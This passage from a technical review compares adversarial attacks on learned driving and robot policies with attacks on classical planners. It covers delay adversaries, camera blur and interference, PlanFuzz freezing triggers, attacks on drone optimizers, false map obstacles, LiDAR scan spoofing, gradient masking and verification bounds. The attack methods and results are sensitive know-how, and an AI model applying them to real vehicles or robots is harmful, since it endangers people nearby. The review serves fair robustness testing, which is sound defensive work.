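GTRS-Dense collided slightly less often under the feature attack than under no attack. A tester who tried only the first three attacks would have concluded that this network rarely crashes under attack. To look for the cause, Bouzidi and colleagues measured how closely each attack's gradient pointed in the direction that makes a collision more likely, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. DERAIL averaged 0.35 and 0.50 on two recorded drives, while DP-Attacker averaged −0.02 and −0.07.

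Adding aims to an attack can weaken it. In a separate test, leaving out the attack's braking term raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 48.7% to 57.0%. Measuring how often an attacker can make a vehicle crash or freeze therefore calls for two separate attacks, one aimed only at crashes and the other only at stopping.

The paper's conclusion gives a top collision rate of 60.4%, but its results list that figure as the rate at which GTRS-DP left the road. The highest collision rate in the comparison is 50.7%. The benchmark scores one planned path at a time, so the results are open-loop. Each altered image took one to two seconds to compute on the graphics card used, which is too slow to attack a car that plans several times a second. DERAIL can instead use a fixed pattern on the back of another vehicle, which needs no computing during the drive. The pattern raised DiffusionDrive's collision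 rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, but GTRS-DP's only from 9.3% to 10.7%. Bouzidi and colleagues tested the pattern by editing it into images, but in a real attack it would be on a physical vehicle.

### Planning an attack over the whole run

The sensor change that most alters the next command may do little harm to the run. In the illustrative example, the robot moves at 0.5 m/s and has 0.25 m of free space on each side when centred in a gap. If an attacker makes the network command a turn of 1 radian per second for one 0.2-second step, well before the gap, the heading changes by 11 degrees and the robot moves about a centimetre sideways. The network can correct this error at the next scan. If the attacker instead waits until the robot is 1.6 m from the gap and keeps up a net turning error of only 0.1 radians per second, the sideways error after t seconds is about ½ × 0.5 × 0.1 × t² metres. It reaches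 0.25 m after 3.2 seconds, as the robot arrives at the edge of the gap.

A gradient attack on one scan at a time can't find this plan, because each step of it looks harmless. The state-adversarial decision process of Zhang and colleagues describes the problem the attacker has to solve. With the policy π fixed, the attacker is the only one making decisions, and the policy is part of the attacker's environment. If the true situation is s, the lowest total score that the attacker can force from there on is:

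V(s) = min over d in B of [ r(s, π(o + d)) + E V(s′) ]

r is the score the robot earns in this step, and s′ is the situation that follows. The first term is the immediate damage and the second is all later damage. An attack on single scans minimizes roughly the first term only. The average of V over the starting situations is the worst-case performance W. If the budget limits how long the attack may last, s must also include the remaining budget.

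Attacking the robot is an ordinary sequential decision problem, so an attacker can train a second policy to do it by reinforcement learning. The attacker rewards this policy when the robot crashes and doesn't need the robot's weights to train it.

*STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) trains an adversary to attack driving policies in the CARLA simulator. The adversary can replace either the camera image or a list of numbers, which includes the car's speed and planned waypoints, with the version from ten steps earlier. It can do this up to 30 times in a run of at most 50 steps. At each step it receives the current observations, the command the driving policy would give without interference, and the number of changes left. It then decides whether to attack and which input to delay. Every delayed image is real, so checking images one at a time would reveal nothing odd. Training took 800,000 steps.

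| Attack | Collisions, PPO policy | Collisions, SAC policy | Collisions, DARRL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Delay one input at random times | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Delay both inputs at random times | 12.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| PGD changes at learned times | 16.8% | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Trained delay adversary | 35.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% |

The rows with delays are the best evidence that planning over the whole run helps an attacker. The trained adversary makes the same kind of change as the random one that delays a single input, but on the PPO policy it caused collisions in 35.6% of runs, compared with 4.0% for the random one. The PGD attacker also learned when to attack, so its lower rate on PPO comes from the kind of change it makes, not from a lack of planning. On DARRL, a policy designed to withstand altered observations, PGD did more harm than delays. Xiong and Chang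 conclude that an evaluation should include both kinds of attack.

They also attacked a policy that uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. The trained adversary raised the policy's collision rate from 2% to 62%, while the PGD attacker left it at 2%. All the tests used one simulated town with fixed weather. The delayed waypoints are not sensor readings, so this attack is slightly broader than a sensor attack.

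### Camera attacks that need no search

Some attacks don't search for the target's weaknesses. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tests three of these on Transfuser and Interfuser, two networks that drive in CARLA with cameras and other sensors. The first simulates the blur that sound can cause by disturbing a camera's stabilizer. The second adds faint traces of objects that aren't there, prepared on a different network. The third simulates coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference. All three change only the camera images. The tests were closed-loop, on one 1,130 m route at 20 steps per second. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

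| Network and attack | Every step | Every 4th step | Every 11th step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser (100 without attack), blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| Transfuser, false objects, lower limit | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 |
| Transfuser, false objects, higher limit | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 |
| Transfuser, severe strips | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser (74.2 without attack), blur | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Interfuser, false objects, lower limit | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
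| Interfuser, false objects, higher limit | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interfuser, severe strips | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

Blur did more harm the more often it occurred, but the other two attacks followed no clear pattern. The lower limit on false objects sometimes did more damage than the higher one. Interfuser scored higher under some attacks than without any, because its clean run was so slow that it timed out. Much of this may be chance, since there was only one route. Multiplying the penalties also exaggerates small differences, since one collision with a vehicle lowers the score from 100 to 60.

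Transfuser scored nearly the same under two attacks but failed in different ways. With blur at every step, the car completed 65% of the route but committed many offences. With severe strips at every step, it left its lane and got stuck after about 3 m, without a recorded offence.

Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which restricts the commands the network can give. This explanation fits the results for blur and false objects, but not those for severe strips at every fourth step, where Interfuser scored 12.6 and Transfuser 100. The two networks also differ in other ways, and nobody tested Interfuser with its controller switched off.

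Attacks like these could be used unchanged on a classical planner's cameras, because they don't depend on how the system processes the image. They also set a minimum standard for attacks that search for weaknesses. If such an attack does less harm than a blur it was allowed to make, its search has failed.

### Thresholds and overcautious rules

A dynamic-window planner's command usually stays the same until a change in the sensor readings blocks an arc, so it gives PGD no direction to follow. An attacker who knows the code can instead target the quantity the planner tests to decide whether an arc is blocked. In the illustrative example, that quantity is the gap's apparent width minus 0.6 m. It falls steadily as the attack gets stronger, and the planner treats the gap as closed once it drops below zero.

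In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) used this idea to build PlanFuzz, a testing tool that looks for situations where a driving planner stops or gives up a manoeuvre for no good reason. They tested it on Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems that make high-level decisions using hand-written rules.

One rule in Apollo shows how the search works. Apollo kept a fixed distance of 0.4 m from every stationary obstacle and treated the car as 2.11 m wide. Suppose a cardboard box sits outside each edge of a 2.7 m lane, the narrowest urban width the paper considers. If both boxes are 0.3 m from the lane, the rule leaves 2.5 m for the car. At 0.2 m it leaves 2.3 m, and at 0.1 m only 2.1 m, so the car stops in an empty lane and stays there. The free width can guide the search because it shrinks as the boxes move closer, while the planner's decision doesn't change until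 the car no longer fits.

PlanFuzz computes such distances for the conditions in the code that lead to a stop. It randomly changes the positions and movements of objects, keeps the variants that come closest to a stop, and changes those again. After each change, it moves the objects so that they don't justify stopping, because otherwise it would mostly find cases where the car should stop. For example, a parked bicycle has to be off the road, and a pedestrian must not be heading for the car's lane.

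The search found nine vulnerabilities:

| Situation | System | What triggers it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Changing lanes | Apollo | A vehicle following behind | Never changes lane |
| Passing a blockage in the opposite lane | Apollo | A vehicle or object in front of the blocking vehicle | Permanent stop |
| Passing a blockage in the opposite lane | Apollo | An object off the road | Permanent stop |
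| Traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian leaving the crossing | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Stop sign | Apollo | A bicycle parked off the road | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | A vehicle moving outside the lane | Emergency stop |

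Most of these come from deliberate caution. At a stop sign, Apollo waits for whoever arrived first, and it treated a parked bicycle as traffic waiting its turn. One probably comes from a coding error in the check for whether anything blocks the car's view before it uses the opposite lane.

PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a vulnerability, starting from driving situations known to lead to one. Without the distances to guide it, it took 208 seconds. A general-purpose testing program found none of the nine vulnerabilities in 24 hours.

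Wan and colleagues looked only for excessive caution, so their results don't show how often an attacker could make these planners crash the car. They gave the planner the objects' true positions and assumed that an attacker puts real objects by the road, so these attacks change the scene. An attacker who could make the sensors report the same objects would trigger the same rules, but would have to keep the false objects in the right places for as long as the car was to remain stopped.

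### Making an optimizer stop at a bad path

Some planners start with a rough path and improve it in small steps, so they do follow slopes. Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, write the problem as:

the path x that minimizes w_d · J_d(x) + w_c · J_c(x, a)

J_d penalizes jerky movement, and J_c penalizes closeness to obstacles, where *a* denotes the obstacles' positions. An attacker who controls one obstacle controls part of *a*, and therefore part of the function that the planner minimizes.

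The optimizer can fail in two ways. If an obstacle sits exactly on the path, the pushes to the left and right can cancel, and the optimizer stops at a path that goes through the obstacle. This is a local minimum or a flat spot, where no small change helps although a very different path would be much better. The function being minimized can also become a long, narrow valley, steep across and almost flat along its length. The condition number κ measures this as the steepest curvature divided by the shallowest. In the textbook case of simple gradient descent on a quadratic function, each step multiplies the error by about (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Reducing the error tenfold then takes about 12 steps when κ is 10 and about 1,150 when κ is 1,000, which is too many for a robot that has to move within a fraction of a second.

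Vemprala and Kapoor's attacker is another robot that moves to wherever it makes the target's planning hardest. It can't see the planner's cost function, so it estimates the difficulty from how much the target turns. Their original method fits a statistical model of the target's turn as a function of the attacker's position, then looks for the position with the largest turn. For speed, the experiments used a simpler rule that puts the attacker on the opposite side from whatever the target is avoiding, so that the target has something to avoid on both sides.

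The experiments covered two drone planners, one of them with two optimizers, in a simulated space with many obstacles. The conservative settings put more weight on avoiding collisions. Each figure is out of 100 flights.

| Planner | Settings | Reached goal, no attacker | Reached goal, attacker present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loco | Default | 98 | 10 |
| Loco | Conservative | 99 | 53 |
| Fast-Planner, L-BFGS | Default | 84 | 11 |
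| Fast-Planner, L-BFGS | Conservative | 100 | 52 |
| Fast-Planner, SLSQP | Default | 88 | 16 |
| Fast-Planner, SLSQP | Conservative | 100 | 44 |

The drones rarely hit the attacker. In all 90 failed flights with Loco's default settings, the drone hit a fixed obstacle. When the attacker moved in a random straight line instead, the drone reached its goal in 90% of flights, so a moving obstacle alone explains little of the effect.

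Raising the collision weight recovered between 28 and 43 flights under attack and also improved results without an attacker. This suggests the default settings, which produced most of the dramatic figures, were a poor baseline for this environment. The failures that remained at the conservative settings are better evidence of a weakness in the method. The test was fairly severe because the attacker knew the map and the target's exact state, but the simulation left out the drones' exact flight dynamics.

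Vemprala and Kapoor suggest that planners without repeated optimization, including neural networks, could avoid the problem. They didn't test any, and avoiding this attack would not protect a network from a gradient attack. Their attack changes the scene itself. The planner would respond the same way to a false obstacle on its map, but a sensor attacker would have to make that obstacle move convincingly.

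### Trying every position on a route

An attacker with few enough options can test them all. *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Szvoren, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacks A*, a standard search method that finds the shortest route through a grid, by adding one false obstacle to the robot's map. The attack program computes the normal route, puts the obstacle at each point along it in turn, reruns A*, and keeps the position that makes the new route longest. For a route of 200 cells, this takes 201 searches. It finds the longest detour that one obstacle of that size can force when placed on the original route.

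In a simulated warehouse with 23 destinations, the attack delayed the robot by an average of 17.8 seconds, or 36%. It worked best at corners and in narrow passages. In 8.7% of cases, the obstacle was either in a poor position or appeared too late because the attack program ran while the robot was already moving. A four-legged robot lost 10 seconds in a tunnel but almost no time on a course with a turn, where the alternative route was about as short. How robust a planner appears can therefore depend on the layout of the building.

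This attack relies on malicious software that writes directly to the map, leaving the scene and the sensor signal unchanged. The delays are therefore probably larger than a sensor attack with the same obstacle would cause, as with the edited costmap in the illustrative example.

Attacks can also cause collisions, not just delays and stops. Szvoren and colleagues describe earlier work by Wu and colleagues on "blindspot" attacks, which use objects to hide other objects. The planner finds a path that is collision-free on its map but runs through an object the sensors never detected. These attacks reportedly raised collision rates to as much as 90%.

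### Misaligning the scan with the map

A robot that plans perfectly will still go wrong if it is mistaken about where it is. Many robots find their position by scan matching, which shifts and rotates the latest LiDAR scan until it fits a map or an earlier scan. A common method is iterative closest point, or ICP. It pairs each scan point p_i with the nearest map point m_i, then finds the rotation R and the shift t that minimize:

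Σ_i ‖R p_i + t − m_i‖²

ICP then pairs the points again from the new position and repeats both steps until the position stops changing. Because it squares the distances, a few badly wrong points strongly affect the result. The pairing is also discrete, so if the starting position is far enough off, the points pair with the wrong objects and ICP settles on a wrong position that looks like a good fit.

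How far an attacker can shift the estimated position depends on the surroundings. Suppose the illustrative attacker moves ten readings 0.5 m closer. In a room where 200 beams help to fix the robot's position in that direction, the estimate shifts by about 10/200 × 0.5 m, or 2.5 cm. In a long corridor, sliding a scan along the smooth side walls doesn't change the fit, so only the beams that reach the end wall show how far along the robot is. If 20 beams reach that wall, altering ten of them by the same amount shifts the estimate by 10/20 × 0.5 m, or 25 cm. Many scan matchers discard pairs of matched points that are too far apart, which would stop a sudden shift of 0.5 m but might not stop a gradual one.

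D-SLAMSpoof, the 2026 successor to the SLAMSpoof attack, targets this stage with false LiDAR points. Fukunaga and Sugawara's simulated attack also targeted it, using random false points. Both attacks change the sensor signal.

Such attacks don't automatically favour either kind of controller. The network in the illustrative example also needs the direction of its goal, so a wrong position misleads both it and the planner. The planner is more vulnerable if it uses a floor plan, because a position error of 25 cm shifts every wall on the plan by 25 cm relative to the robot, which exceeds the planner's safety margin of 10 cm.

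### Which attack tools carry over

The studies of learned policies and of planners mostly make different kinds of change:

| Attack | Target | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed image pattern (Kalra and colleagues) | Learned | Sensor signal |
| DERAIL | Learned | Sensor signal, or the scene when it uses a pattern on a vehicle |
| Delayed inputs (Xiong and Chang) | Learned | Sensor signal, and the planned waypoints |
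| Blur, false objects, strips (Sahu and colleagues) | Learned | Sensor signal |
| PlanFuzz | Classical | Scene |
| Moving robot (Vemprala and Kapoor) | Classical | Scene |
| False obstacle (Szvoren and colleagues) | Classical | The map in the robot's software |
| D-SLAMSpoof | Scan matching | Sensor signal |

The drone planner's drop from 98 successful flights to 10 can't be compared with the robot arm's drop from 96% to 1%, because the planner had correct information about a difficult scene, while the arm had false information about an ordinary one. To test both under sensor attack, the tester has to turn the planner attacks into false readings that fit the shared budget. A false box 0.5 m wide covers about six beams from 5 m away, which is within the illustrative limit of ten, but 14 beams from 2 m away, which exceeds it. A LiDAR attacker therefore couldn't create some of the situations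 that PlanFuzz finds.

The search methods themselves carry over to different degrees:

| Search method | Learned policy | Dynamic-window planner |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | Work directly, given the weights | Need a smooth substitute for the planner |
| Following the distance to a threshold | Works where the network chooses between candidates | Works directly, given the code |
| Making an optimizer's problem harder | Irrelevant unless the policy optimizes while it runs | Irrelevant, because it compares a fixed set of arcs |
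| Trying every change | Works for very small budgets | Works for very small budgets |
| Evolutionary or statistical search | Works from outputs alone | Works from outputs alone |
| Adversary trained on whole runs | Works from outputs alone | Works from outputs alone |

An attacker could plausibly build a smooth substitute for a dynamic-window planner. DERAIL's weighted average would work just as well on the planner's 800 arcs, since both systems score a list of candidates and take the best one. The attacker would also have to replace each yes-or-no step, such as marking a cell or rejecting an arc, with a gradual one. Sensor changes found this way may fail on the real planner, so the tester has to check each one there.

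An attacker without the network's weights can estimate its gradient by changing one distance at a time, which takes 361 evaluations for one scan. The same procedure mostly returns zeros on the planner. Evolutionary search and trained adversaries are more useful for black-box tests because they need only the outcome of a run and can be given the same objective against both systems.

A trained adversary most directly matches the definition of worst-case performance, but it needs a lot of training. The 800,000 training steps that Xiong and Chang used would amount to 8,000 crossings in the illustrative example, at 100 scans each, and the example allows only 1,000. Each step would also take longer to compute against the planner. The adversary would learn faster if the tester let it choose only a sector, a false distance and a starting time instead of 360 separate changes. But it could then miss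 subtler attacks, and the network may be more vulnerable to those than the planner is.

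## Checking that both systems were attacked equally hard

Suppose a tester in the illustrative example gives both systems the same attack budget, but attacks the network with PGD and only adds random noise to the planner's scans. The network fails in 30% of the 200 scenes and the planner in 17%. These figures are invented and separate from the earlier tables. The planner's failure rate is 13 percentage points lower, but only the network faced an attack that searched for damaging changes. The planner might have failed much more often under a similar search.

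Attacking the learned policy harder than the classical planner is probably the most common way to make such a comparison unfair. Researchers can use ready-made gradient attacks on networks but have to write an attack for each planner, so they may just add noise to the planner's sensor data, which takes one line of code.

Testing with random changes can greatly understate what an attacker could do. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then altered the measured angle of the pole by up to 0.07 degrees at every step. In a million steps of random changes, the pole never leaned more than about 0.07 degrees. When they designed the sequence of changes under the same limit, it leaned 0.44 degrees, six times as far. The designed changes excited a resonance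 by pushing in time with the natural swing of the pole and its controller, while random pushes mostly cancel out. Hand-written controllers can have resonances too.

### Gradient masking

Running projected gradient descent (PGD) on both systems would not make the test fair. PGD has no useful gradient to follow on the planner, so the planner would seem unaffected, although false sensor readings that make a gap look blocked would still stop it.

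Gradient masking occurs when a system has no useful gradients, so gradient attacks fail even though other attacks would succeed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, without exceeding the attack budgets in the original papers.

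They describe three causes, and planners can have all of them even if nobody intended a defence:

| Cause of masking | Where a planner has it | How Athalye and colleagues got round it in classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| A step with no usable gradient | Marking a map cell, rejecting an arc | Run the real step, but take the gradient from a smooth substitute |
| Randomness | Random samples in planners such as RRT | Average the gradient over many random draws |
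| A very long calculation | Improving a path over hundreds of small steps | Rewrite the input so that the gradient bypasses the calculation |

The middle column is an analogy, because Athalye and colleagues attacked only classifiers. For a dynamic-window planner, the smooth substitute is the most useful of these techniques. Athalye and colleagues used the substitute only to find the direction of the next change, and ran the real defence to see its effect. In some cases, using the substitute for both steps made the attack far weaker or useless. A tester should therefore run the real planner at every step of the search, not only to check the final result.

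Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a gradient attack is not working properly:

- A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget does no more damage.
- An attack with no limit on its changes sometimes fails.

Ahmed's grid robots showed the first of these, since the ordinary policy did far worse under a one-step attack than under a ten-step one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in voting, reports a clear case of the last, a network that still classified 16% of images correctly under an attack that could set every pixel to any value. The same check works for robots. If the attacker may put false echoes anywhere, a search for attacks that can't freeze the planner in every scene is faulty.

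Passing all five checks does not prove that an attack is strong. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that some cases of masking show none of the signs. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, concludes that no single procedure yet deals with masking in every kind of system.

### What adaptive attacks have shown

An adaptive attack gets round masking because the attacker designs it for the particular system, including its defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues as part of the evidence that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break published defences. It found the same problem in language models. Attacks adapted to twelve defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers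 had reported success rates near zero. Language models are very different from LiDAR systems, but treating added noise as an attack on a planner is the same mistake, because the noise isn't designed for that planner.

A stronger attack doesn't always change whether a system appears robust. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct an image to remove an attacker's changes. One compression model resisted attacks that used gradients computed through the defence, but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used substitute gradients. Another lost little accuracy under any of the adaptive attacks. A tester can't know in advance which of these models a planner will resemble.

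Conventional controllers also need to be tested with adaptive attacks. In *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026), an attacker and a controller take turns in a simulation. The controller is given the exact form of the last attack and adjusts to it, which recovers some of the lost performance. The attacker then designs a new attack, and performance falls further from round to round.

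### Searching equally hard

A fair test can start by running the same black-box search against both systems, with the same number of simulated crossings for each. An evolutionary search, for example, varies the most damaging attacks found so far, much like PlanFuzz. In the illustrative example, each attack could consist of a sector, a false distance and a starting time. The search should use a graded measure, such as the robot's smallest clearance or its remaining distance, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show when an attack nearly succeeded.

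Attacks this simple may still suit the planner better than the network. The tester therefore adds the best attack tailored to each system, such as PGD or a trained adversary for the network and a search guided by the apparent gap width for the planner.

Each attack also needs tuning on the system it targets. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained six hardened policies for simulated walking and running robots. They attacked each policy with 432 settings of one attack, PA-AD, and found that the strongest 5% of settings overlapped little between policies. Because the strongest settings differed even among networks that control the same kinds of robot, settings tuned on a network are unlikely to be the best ones for a planner.

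For their main results, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each policy, compared with 30 to 216 in the earlier work they cite. The attackers came from three families. Robust SARSA trains a network to estimate how good each action is, and uses it to steer the policy towards bad ones. SA-RL trains a second policy that outputs the changes to the readings directly. PA-AD trains a second policy to choose a harmful action, then calculates a change that will induce it. These are the lowest scores that each family caused for three of the policies on a simulated two-legged walker, where higher is better:

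| Policy | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 | 2,155 |
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 | 401 |

PA-ATLA beats Advis, the paper's proposed method, under two of the three attack families, but Robust SARSA reduces its score to 1,624, below Advis's worst score. A tester who had tried only SA-RL would have scored PA-ATLA more than twice as high as Advis. Andam and colleagues also used the full set of attackers to choose each method's training settings, so all the policies may look more robust here than they would against new attackers.

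The tester should score each system by its worst result because a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. An average over attacks can hide severe failures. In another of their tests, Andam and colleagues found that the policy with the best average score failed catastrophically under some attackers. In the illustrative example, a scene counts as a failure if any of the attacks makes the robot fail there. The combined failure rate may therefore be higher than the rate for any single attack.

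### When to stop searching

The budget in the earlier example allowed 1,000 simulated crossings per system, which is only five per scene. A limit like that may describe what one attacker can afford, but a tester who wants to estimate worst-case performance should search until more effort stops finding new failures. These invented results come from the shared search:

| Simulated crossings per scene (illustrative) | Policy, failures | Planner, failures |
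|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 13% |
| 50 | 19% | 18% |
| 500 | 24% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 25% | 20% |

The planner looks slightly worse than the policy with five crossings per scene but better with 500, and the results barely change beyond 500. The last row requires a million crossings per system, or about 5,600 processor-hours if each crossing takes 20 seconds and one processor core simulates in real time. Andam and colleagues report using a similar amount, roughly 8,300 processor-hours, to test six methods on one type of robot.

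They also tried a search that needed less computing time, using random samples of 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings of Robust SARSA. No sample found a stronger attack than the full grid did, but the larger samples came closer. A tester with little computing time can therefore use random samples, as long as both systems are attacked with the same number of settings and the report gives that number.

When results level off, this shows only that one search method has stopped finding new failures. PGD on the planner, for example, levels off immediately at zero failures. In the illustrative example, the tailored attacks find failure rates of 30% for the policy and 22% for the planner, both higher than the longest shared search finds. The example assumes that these failures include every one the other attacks found, so these rates are also the worst results across all the attacks.

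Replaying each system's attacks on the other is a useful final check. The budget limits changes to the sensor readings, so any attack designed for the network is also allowed against the planner. If one of these attacks makes the planner fail in a scene where the search for attacks on the planner had found none, that search was too weak. If none of them transfers, the tester learns much less, since Kalra and colleagues found that attacks often fail to transfer even between copies of one network. But *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) cites work by Korkmaz in which even hardened game-playing agents were vulnerable to changes that did not depend on the particular agent.

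### Why two attack results do not rank two systems

Even a thorough search can miss an attack. Let F be the worst-case failure rate, or 1 − W. Every scene in which the tester has found a successful attack counts towards F, so the share of such scenes is a lower limit L. An upper limit U requires a proof that no permitted attack can succeed in a given scene. Then:

L ≤ F ≤ U, where U = 1 − (number of scenes with a proof) / 200

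Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, whereas its designer has to show that every attack fails.

In the example, the tailored search raises the planner's failures from 17% to 22%, so 5 of the original 13 points came from unequal effort. The remaining 8 points may be a real difference, but both results are only lower limits on the true failure rates. If the true rates were 30% for the policy and 45% for the planner, the tester could still get these results by missing many attacks on the planner.

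Ignoring sampling error, the planner is certainly the more robust of the two in these scenes only if someone proves that it fails in under 30% of them:

| Scenes in which a proof shows that the planner succeeds (illustrative) | Planner's worst-case failure rate | Is the order settled? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% to 100% | No |
| 120 | 22% to 40% | No |
| 141 | 22% to 29.5% | Yes |
| 156 | Exactly 22% | Yes |

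The policy needs no proof, because the attacks have already shown that it fails in at least 30% of scenes. If a stronger attack on the policy raised that figure to 41%, proofs in 120 scenes would be enough.

An upper limit can be correct and still be useless. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove the following limit on how much an attack can lower a policy's total reward:

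loss ≤ 2R / (1 − γ)² · D

R is the largest reward or penalty in one step, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and D measures how much the attack changes the policy's action probabilities, from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, the limit on the loss is 20,000 × R × D. But the total reward always lies between −100R and 100R, so no loss can exceed 200R, and the formula is informative only when D is below 0.01. The result also corrects the constant in an earlier published limit, by only about 1% at this discount.

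### What verification can prove about a network

Verification means proving mathematically that a system has some property in every case a model allows. For a network controller, the proof has to cover the feedback loop as well as the network. Wang and colleagues first assume that the measured angle of the pole stays within some range. They find the limits on the network's commands for that range, then use a model of the cart to calculate how far those commands and the attack could move the pole. If the result lies within the assumed range, the pole can never leave it. Otherwise, they widen the range and try again.

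For one limit on the pole's angle, their method guaranteed safety against attacks more than five times as large as an older method could handle. For attacks of less than about 0.014 degrees, their guarantee nearly matched the results of their own attack, so the worst case was known almost exactly. For larger attacks, the gap between the two widened, and nobody knows whether the controller is safe within that gap. The method assumes that a linear model describes the cart and pole to within a limited error. The tests altered one measurement, and the network had only 16 units in each hidden layer.

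Verification is much harder with a LiDAR. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) proved that a network using LiDAR can drive a one-tenth-scale racing car safely round one right-hand turn from any starting point in a strip 20 cm wide. To make this feasible, they used only 21 of the LiDAR's 1,081 beams and divided the strip into 8,236 pieces. Each piece took about three hours to verify on average, so verifying them one after another would take nearly three years.

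The proof also depends on a model of the errors. Shiny surfaces made some beams show a gap where there was a wall, and Waite and colleagues trained a network to predict which beams this would affect. They call these errors adversarial because they change abruptly from place to place, but no attacker chose them. The model predicted 87% of whole scans correctly, and its mistakes sometimes changed the steering command by the full 30 degrees available. The proof covers the modelled errors, but an attacker who chose which beams to alter could cause others.

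### What verification can prove about a planner

A planner's safety rule is easier to analyse because an engineer wrote it down. The proofs in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* include one for a controller based on the dynamic window approach that knows its own position only to within an error Δ. For stationary obstacles, the controller may choose a new arc only if the nearest obstacle is farther away than

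v²/2b + Δ + (A/b + 1) · (Aτ²/2 + τv)

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking rate, A its maximum acceleration and τ the time between decisions. The first term is the braking distance. The last term allows for the robot speeding up until its next decision and then needing more room to stop. With this rule, the robot never hits an obstacle while moving, no matter how the errors vary within the limit. The rule depends only on the distance between the robot and the obstacle, so a limited error in a LiDAR distance should have the same effect as an error in position.

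Suppose the illustrative robot brakes and accelerates at 0.5 m/s², decides every 0.2 seconds, and is centred in a 0.9 m gap with 0.25 m on each side. The rule then lets it move at about 0.3 m/s with no error and 0.2 m/s with an error Δ of 0.1 m. Once Δ reaches 0.23 m, the rule doesn't let it enter the gap. This example shows how a robot can be proved safe and still freeze. The proofs that a robot makes progress towards its goal are separate. The paper also proves a less cautious rule, which considers how close obstacles are to the arc.

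These guarantees assume that the robot brakes as the model predicts and that the error stays within Δ. An attacker who completely hides an obstacle breaks the second assumption. The guarantees cover any controller that obeys the rule, not only classical planners, so an engineer could apply the same check to a network's output, much like NavRL's safety shield.

In the illustrative comparison, a proof of this kind could show which system collides less, but not which fails less. Suppose it rules out collisions for the planner under the shared budget, so all of the planner's known failures are freezes, while 36 of the policy's 60 failures are collisions. The planner's worst-case collision rate is then zero, and the policy's is at least 18%. But the planner might still freeze in more than 60 scenes.

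To put an upper limit on the number of freezes, the tester must prove for each scene that the planner reaches the far side. Part of the proof can be simple arithmetic. If the attacker can change each distance by at most 0.1 m and the robot knows its position, every false point lies within 0.1 m of a real surface. A 0.9 m gap then never looks narrower than 0.7 m. The planner needs only 0.6 m, so the attack can't close the gap on the map. The tester would still have to prove that the planner drives through the gap instead of oscillating in front of it.

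## Measuring trajectories and testing the difference

After the attacks, the tester has a recording of every crossing by both systems and has to reduce each one to a few measures. The choice of measures can determine which system looks more robust.

| Measure | What it records | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of runs that reach the goal in time without contact | Whether the failed runs crashed or stopped |
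| Collision rate | Share of runs with contact | Robots that avoid contact by not moving |
| Freezing rate | Share of runs that stop or find no path although a safe one exists | Robots that keep moving when they should stop |
| Least true clearance | Smallest real distance to an obstacle during a run | Speed and time spent that close |
| Travel time | Time taken to reach the goal | Runs that never reach it |
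| Success weighted by path length | Success, with a deduction for long routes | Speed, near misses and the type of failure |
| Deviation from a reference path | Distance from a path chosen in advance | Whether leaving the path was the right decision |

### Collisions, freezes and travel time

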